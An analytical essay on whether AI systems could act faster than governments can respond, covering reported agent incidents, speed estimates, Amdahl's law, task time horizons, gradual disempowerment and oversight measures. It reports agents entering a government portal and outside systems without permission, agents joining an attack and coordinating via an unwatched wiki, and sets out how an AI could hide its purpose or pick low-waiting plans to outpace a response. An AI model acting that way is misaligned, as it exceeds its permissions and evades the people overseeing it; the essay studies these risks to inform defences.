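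The known delays are probably underestimates as well. Nobody can measure a delay until someone finds the incident, and OpenAI was still working through its logs in the autumn. The companies also hold most of the evidence, as Stone stresses, so outsiders usually have to accept the discovery dates the companies give.

There is almost no public evidence of how quickly authoritarian states responded. Australia's timeline is detailed because a minister had to release nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a senator had requested. An agent could have entered a Chinese or Russian government website that same summer without the public hearing of it. In the one reported case involving a Chinese model, the model tried to connect to a server in China without permission during a test, and this became public because a Canadian company reported it. We therefore can't tell from the 2026 incidents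 whether an authoritarian government would have acted sooner.

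## How much faster than a government an AI system could act

The agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal needed about an hour at most, and the site went offline 89 days later, so the response took more than 2,000 times as long as the access. Most of that delay passed before anyone had noticed the access, so the ratio is a poor forecast of how quickly a government would respond if it were actively trying to stop an AI system. But some researchers expect a gap this large, or far larger, even when governments are trying hard to keep up.

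### From transistor speed to thinking speed

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who does research at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, thinks digital minds may eventually run ten million times faster than ours, because transistors can switch about that much faster than brain cells fire. To such minds, we would seem as still as plants or rocks. He likes to introduce the idea with a video of people at a railway station, slowed down about a hundredfold, in which they hardly move.

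The ten-million-fold advantage comes from dividing a billion switchings a second by roughly a hundred nerve impulses a second. But one switching does much less than one impulse. If it took 1,000 switchings to do the work of an impulse, the advantage would fall to 10,000. If chips were also 100,000 times worse than the brain at working in parallel, as a reply in the forum discussion *Good depictions of speed mismatches between advanced AI* supposes, the ten-million-fold advantage would fall to a hundredfold. A comment under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* puts the limit for purpose-built hardware at one to two million times brain speed. It estimates that this would take about 2,400 times as much hardware as GPT-4 reportedly ran on, so an AI that escaped onto ordinary computers would be far slower.

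These are rough guesses by forum users, but 100 and 1,000,000 are reasonable low and high figures. The table converts some response times from earlier cases into the working time an AI would have at each speed.

| Response | Actual time | At 100 times human speed | At 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president's decision on a nuclear response | 10 minutes | 17 hours | 19 years |
| Seoul vote against martial law | 2 hours 40 minutes | 11 days | 304 years |
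| Wuhan lockdown, from the first doctor's report | 27 days | 7 years | 74,000 years |
| EU AI Act's first high-risk duties, from the proposal | 6 years 7 months | 660 years | 6.6 million years |

Thinking faster doesn't make the rest of the world move faster, so the last column, though alarming, is misleading. Light needs about 0.11 seconds to travel from London to Sydney and back. For a system thinking a million times faster than a person, that delay would be equivalent to 31 hours for a person. Machines are also limited by energy. The energy of a moving object rises with the square of its speed, so a drone that flew 100 times faster would need at least 10,000 times the energy.

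AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* uses the stopping distance of a car as an analogy, much as Wiener did. A car at 100 km/h covers 28 metres in the second before its driver brakes, and even perfect brakes can't reduce that distance. In a government's response, everything from noticing the problem to giving the order corresponds to the driver's reaction, and only carrying out the order corresponds to braking.

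AI Impacts distinguishes four things that might speed up: what AI systems do, how soon better ones appear, how soon they produce other new technologies, and how fast society changes as a result. Only the first concerns a single AI system acting faster than a government. AI Impacts also lists objections, including that AI could help people detect and respond to dangers sooner, and that it is unclear how much societies' survival has ever depended on deliberate steering.

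### A century of technology in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) is mainly about the speed of technological change. It describes a scenario in which everything invented between 1925 and 2025 arrives within ten years. At that pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and "filled with far more risks".

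States spent 42 months negotiating the WHO Pandemic Agreement. If technology moved ten times faster and governments did not, the same period would bring as much technical change as 35 years would at today's pace. The EU had to rewrite its AI Act halfway through because chatbots arrived, and with technology moving ten times faster, legislators might have to start again several times.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade to produce tenfold progress. They assume that progress rises only with the 0.75 power of effort, because researchers sometimes duplicate one another's work. Tenfold progress then requires 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5, times the effort at once. Discoveries also get harder to make, so effort would have to keep growing by 40% a year, which multiplies it by 29 over ten years. Multiplying the two factors gives about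 620. In their cautious scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold every year after it matches that of human researchers, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

This leaves a large margin, but it treats research as pure thought, when scientists also have to wait for drug trials and build laboratories. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a different model, in which extra researchers can soon do little but wait for experiments. The ten-million-fold increase then speeds up progress only about 13 times, before allowing for discoveries getting harder, and they concede that the case "no longer seems clear". They still expect a century of progress in a decade, partly because rapid progress in mathematics, computing and simulation could make up for slower fields. That may be right on average, but governments would have much less to react to if the progress were in mathematics than if it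 were in weapons.

### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. If a share *w* of a plan has to wait for people or physical processes, and the rest goes *s* times faster, the whole plan goes

1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

times faster. Suppose a tenth of the plan must wait and the rest goes 1,000 times faster. The plan as a whole then goes 9.9 times faster, and no increase in thinking speed could raise this above ten.

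| Share of the plan that must wait | Whole plan, if the rest goes 100 times faster | If the rest goes 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times faster | 2 times faster |
| 10% | 9 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 50 times | 100 times |
| 0.01% | 99 times | 9,900 times |

For most plans, the share that has to wait therefore matters much more than whether AI will think a hundred or a million times faster than people, which makes very little difference.

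That share isn't fixed, however. An AI could choose a plan that involves less waiting, such as renting a factory instead of building one. It could also wait for several things at once. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects powerful AI to be able to do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and giving people instructions. Such a system could telephone 1,000 suppliers at once. Each call would still last as long as the supplier took to talk, and each would increase the chance that somebody became suspicious and told the police.

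### A digital plan and a factory

Two hypothetical plans show how much this matters. In the first, human experts would need 200 hours to break into a company's network and copy its files. They would spend 198 of those hours reading and writing code and two waiting for other computers. An AI working 100 times faster would finish in about four hours, and one working a million times faster would still need just over two.

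The second plan is to build a factory and start production, which would take people 48 months. Design and paperwork take 12 months, permits and contracts take six, construction takes 18, and installing and testing the machines takes another 12. If only the design and paperwork speed up, the AI that is a hundred times faster needs 36 months and four days, and the one that is a million times faster needs 36 months.

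The next table compares these plans with three response times, assuming that the first signal appears on the day the AI starts.

| Response time | Digital plan (4 hours) | Factory plan (36 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | the response comes an hour before the AI finishes | the response comes almost 3 years early |
| 4 weeks | the AI finishes almost 4 weeks early | the response comes about 35 months early |
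| 4 years | the AI finishes almost 4 years early | the AI finishes a year early |

Only a response prepared in advance could stop the digital plan. A government could stop the factory with an ordinary order, probably without a new law, because building inspectors can already close a site. An AI could improve its chances by keeping its purpose secret, since nobody would have a reason to act against a factory that made something harmless for 35 months.

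The AI also gains less by finishing first if people can undo the result. Exchanges cancelled thousands of trades after the 2010 crash, and a company can restore deleted files from a backup, but it can't make a stolen design secret again. The digital plan is most dangerous when it begins a longer one, for example if the AI steals money and uses it to hire people. From then on, the plan again involves a lot of waiting.

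### How long a task today's agents can finish

Both examples assume the AI can carry out the whole plan, which is a separate question from speed. METR, the group that investigated the Hugging Face attack, measures this ability with a "time horizon". It gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for each one. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

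MacAskill and Moorhouse cited a doubling time of about seven months for the length of tasks AI can complete, and thought AI might automate many month-long tasks within three to six years. The trend has since sped up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024. In May 2026 METR gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put the recent doubling time at roughly four months. At that rate, a 16-hour horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours in a little over a year.

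The figures have serious limits. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. A 16-hour horizon means that the model fails half the time at tasks of that length. It doesn't measure how fast the model is or how long it can work unattended. A plan that needed ten such tasks in a row, with one attempt at each, would succeed about one time in 1,000. An agent that can recognise its failures and try again would do much better, but repeated failures may attract attention.

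The tests also include little waiting for other people. In OpenAI's research, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026). By Amdahl's law, the time people take to step in limits how much a faster AI system could speed up those tasks.

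### Whether organisations will slow AI down

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will affect the world slowly even if the models improve quickly, because organisations take decades to adopt a technology where mistakes can do serious harm. They examined about 50 uses of prediction software in decisions about people, such as assessing criminals or insurance customers, and most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One reason is that newer software can fail in unforeseen ways. A tool for detecting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could not safely let them learn by trial and error.

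The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very fast progress, replies that Narayanan and Kapoor are looking at the most cautious users, while the boldest will determine how fast AI is adopted. Doctors began consulting ChatGPT without needing hospitals to approve it, and in one study 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. The group's scenario depends only on AI companies, governments and armed forces adopting AI early. The group also objects to treating the 20 years of work on self-driving cars as proof that AI must always learn slowly, since teenagers learn to drive in a few months and future AI may need far less data than today's.

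Much of this evidence concerns different uses of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly describe decisions that an organisation hands over to software, whereas a doctor who consults ChatGPT still makes the decision, at human speed. They also point out that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project's argument is stronger when the adopter is in a hurry. Enow's *The 30-Day problem* reports that in January 2026 the Pentagon ordered the newest AI models to be in use within 30 days of their public release.

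The AI Futures Project and Narayanan and Kapoor disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. The AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that present obstacles hardly matter. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI research to be automated gradually. The AI Futures Project replies that gradual change can still be dangerously fast.

In a contest between an AI and a government, slow adoption of AI protects some systems better than others. If hospitals and power companies don't let AI control their equipment, it will be harder for an AI to do damage through them. But slow adoption would not have protected the Medicare portal, because the agent got in without the portal's operators having to adopt it.

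### Who responds first, and how agents coordinate

Comparing an AI with a government can also leave out the company that runs the AI, which may be best placed to stop it. If the AI runs on the company's own computers, the company can switch them off without asking a minister or a court. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI acted before any government publicly did.

A company has most of the advantages that made other fast decisions possible, but it often lacks a clear trigger, as the Medicare case showed. It may also lose money or customers if it stops the model, and it can't switch off copies running on somebody else's computers.

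Large groups of AI agents face some of the same coordination problems as large groups of people. Suppose 1,200 agents must combine one report each. By Radner's formula, 600 of them could do it in 12 steps, just as 600 people could. If each step takes a person ten minutes, the people need two hours, while agents working 100 times faster need 72 seconds. The agents are still slowed by the size of their group, but not enough for a government to keep up with them.

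Disagreement might slow AI agents more. In the Hugging Face case, only some of the agents joined the attack. Copies of the same model may agree more easily than ministers from rival parties, because training has given them similar tendencies. But they may also share blind spots, so that none of them catches the others' errors.

### Losing control slowly

People could lose control to AI without any sudden contest. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. In the US, wages make up about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, less money would go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

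A firm that requires human approval loses business to firms that don't, so it drops the requirement or closes. People might try to protect themselves through politics, but by then the companies that profit from automation would have more money to influence it. No AI in this account has to plan anything or act faster than people.

The process could take decades, which should give legislatures that need five years to pass a law enough time to respond. But governments tend to put off slow problems, because no single event forces them onto a crowded agenda. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, add that elections and regulation correct mistakes over years or decades, while the technology keeps changing. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is weaker if people keep skills that AI cannot replace cheaply, or if voters tax AI profits while they still can.

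Although Critch made the slow-motion comparison, he doesn't think the danger depends entirely on a fast takeover. He personally estimates a 35% chance that humanity dies out after losing control of one of the first AI systems with general human abilities, and a further 50% chance that it dies out by gradually ceding control to such systems.

### Permission in advance and automatic limits

The digital plan would finish in four hours, so someone would already need permission to stop it when it began. Enow, a public policy student at Oxford, suggests that elected representatives set broad limits and let standing expert bodies make rapid technical decisions within them, subject to later review. For example, a law might let a duty officer order a data centre to suspend any agent that enters an outside system without permission.

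As with missile warnings, most alarms under such a rule would be false, because real cases are rare. Anthropic found three in more than 140,000 test runs. A monitor that caught all three but also stopped one in every thousand harmless runs would have stopped about 143 runs, and only 2% of those stops would have been justified. That many false alarms would be disastrous with nuclear missiles, but it is acceptable for test runs because engineers can check a suspended run and restart it the same day. It would not be acceptable if the agent were running a hospital's equipment.

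Automatic limits depend even less on people reacting quickly. A company can cap how much an AI agent spends, cut off its internet access or make its permissions expire after an hour. Like the five-second pause in futures trading, these limits work before anyone understands what is happening.

Amdahl's law helps the defenders here. If ten steps of the digital plan each require a person's approval, and each approval takes an hour, the plan takes 14 hours instead of four, and faster thinking by the AI would save almost no time. But more agents require more staff to check their requests. If 1,200 agents each make one request an hour and a careful check takes two minutes, 40 people would have to check requests without a break. Tired staff may start approving everything. Competition would also push companies to remove the checks, as Kulveit and colleagues warn, unless a law required every company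 to keep them.

An agent may also find a route that the limits don't cover. Nobody had thought to watch the German wiki where agents left messages for each other. Limits on what an agent can reach are therefore safer than lists of forbidden actions, though they make the agent less useful.

### AI-assisted government

Governments could use AI to act faster, which is one of the objections AI Impacts lists. The benefit would depend on which step in a decision is slow. Noticing the pattern took about 80 of the 94 days before the full ByHeart recall. If software that compared patients' histories had cut those 80 days to eight, and nothing else had changed, the recall would have come after about 22 days.

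The same software would speed up a treaty much less. It could draft a compromise in seconds, but ministers would still have to accept it. Fixed schedules also slow governments down. American regulators met to consider the first COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after its trial results, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a rule requiring 15 days' public notice of such meetings may have been one reason. Faster computing would not shorten a notice period, but legislators could write an exception for emergencies in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend removing such obstacles, and building AI tools for negotiation and advice, before progress speeds up.

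Some proposals would change who takes part in a decision. In *Rethinking Democracy for the Age of AI* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier imagines an AI that votes for its owner thousands of times a day, based on the preferences it has inferred. He is wary of the idea because a large company might control the AI and citizens might forget how to run a democracy. Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to record the reasons behind people's values as well as their choices, so that people could renegotiate rules faster. They describe this approach as "still mostly theoretical".

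A government that let AI make its decisions could match the speed of an AI actor. But nobody in that government would have time to check the decisions, so the problem Wiener described would arise within the government itself. Using AI to notice and report events is safer than using it to give orders, because officials can test a warning before they act on it.

### The autocrat's information problem

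Schneier observes that autocracies lack reliable ways to learn how their policies are working. AI might provide one. Stalin could read only a small part of what officials sent him, while a modern ruler could have software read every report and compare it with satellite pictures, electricity use and bank payments. A governor who falsely reported a good harvest would have to fake all of that evidence too. The software could also bypass the layers of officials who soften bad news to protect their careers.

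The first argument against AI acting much faster than a government is that it depends on what people disclose. AI can't analyse a case that a hospital never enters, and doctors in Wuhan needed local approval to use the reporting system. People who know that software reads their messages will also hide their opinions more carefully.

Censorship can affect the models themselves. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), by the political scientists Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts, compared language software trained on two Chinese encyclopedias: Baidu Baike, which is censored, and the Chinese version of Wikipedia, which China blocks. It found that the two had learned very different associations with ideas such as democracy and freedom. A ruler who relied on software trained on censored text might get his own propaganda back as analysis. His engineers may also adjust the system until it stops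 producing unwelcome answers, to protect their careers.

Errors also last longer when nobody is allowed to challenge them. Enow mentions Chinese COVID-tracking apps whose false positives confined people to their homes, and argues that such failures get worse without independent review. A democracy can make the same mistake, but the people it harms can go to a newspaper or a court.

AI is therefore most likely to help an autocrat learn about things that instruments can measure without relying on his officials, such as crops, troop movements or radiation. At Chernobyl, automatic readings sent straight to Moscow could have saved hours. AI should help him least in learning what people think and why a policy is failing, because that evidence has to come from people who are afraid. It would not make him act in either case, as Stalin's response to warnings of famine shows.
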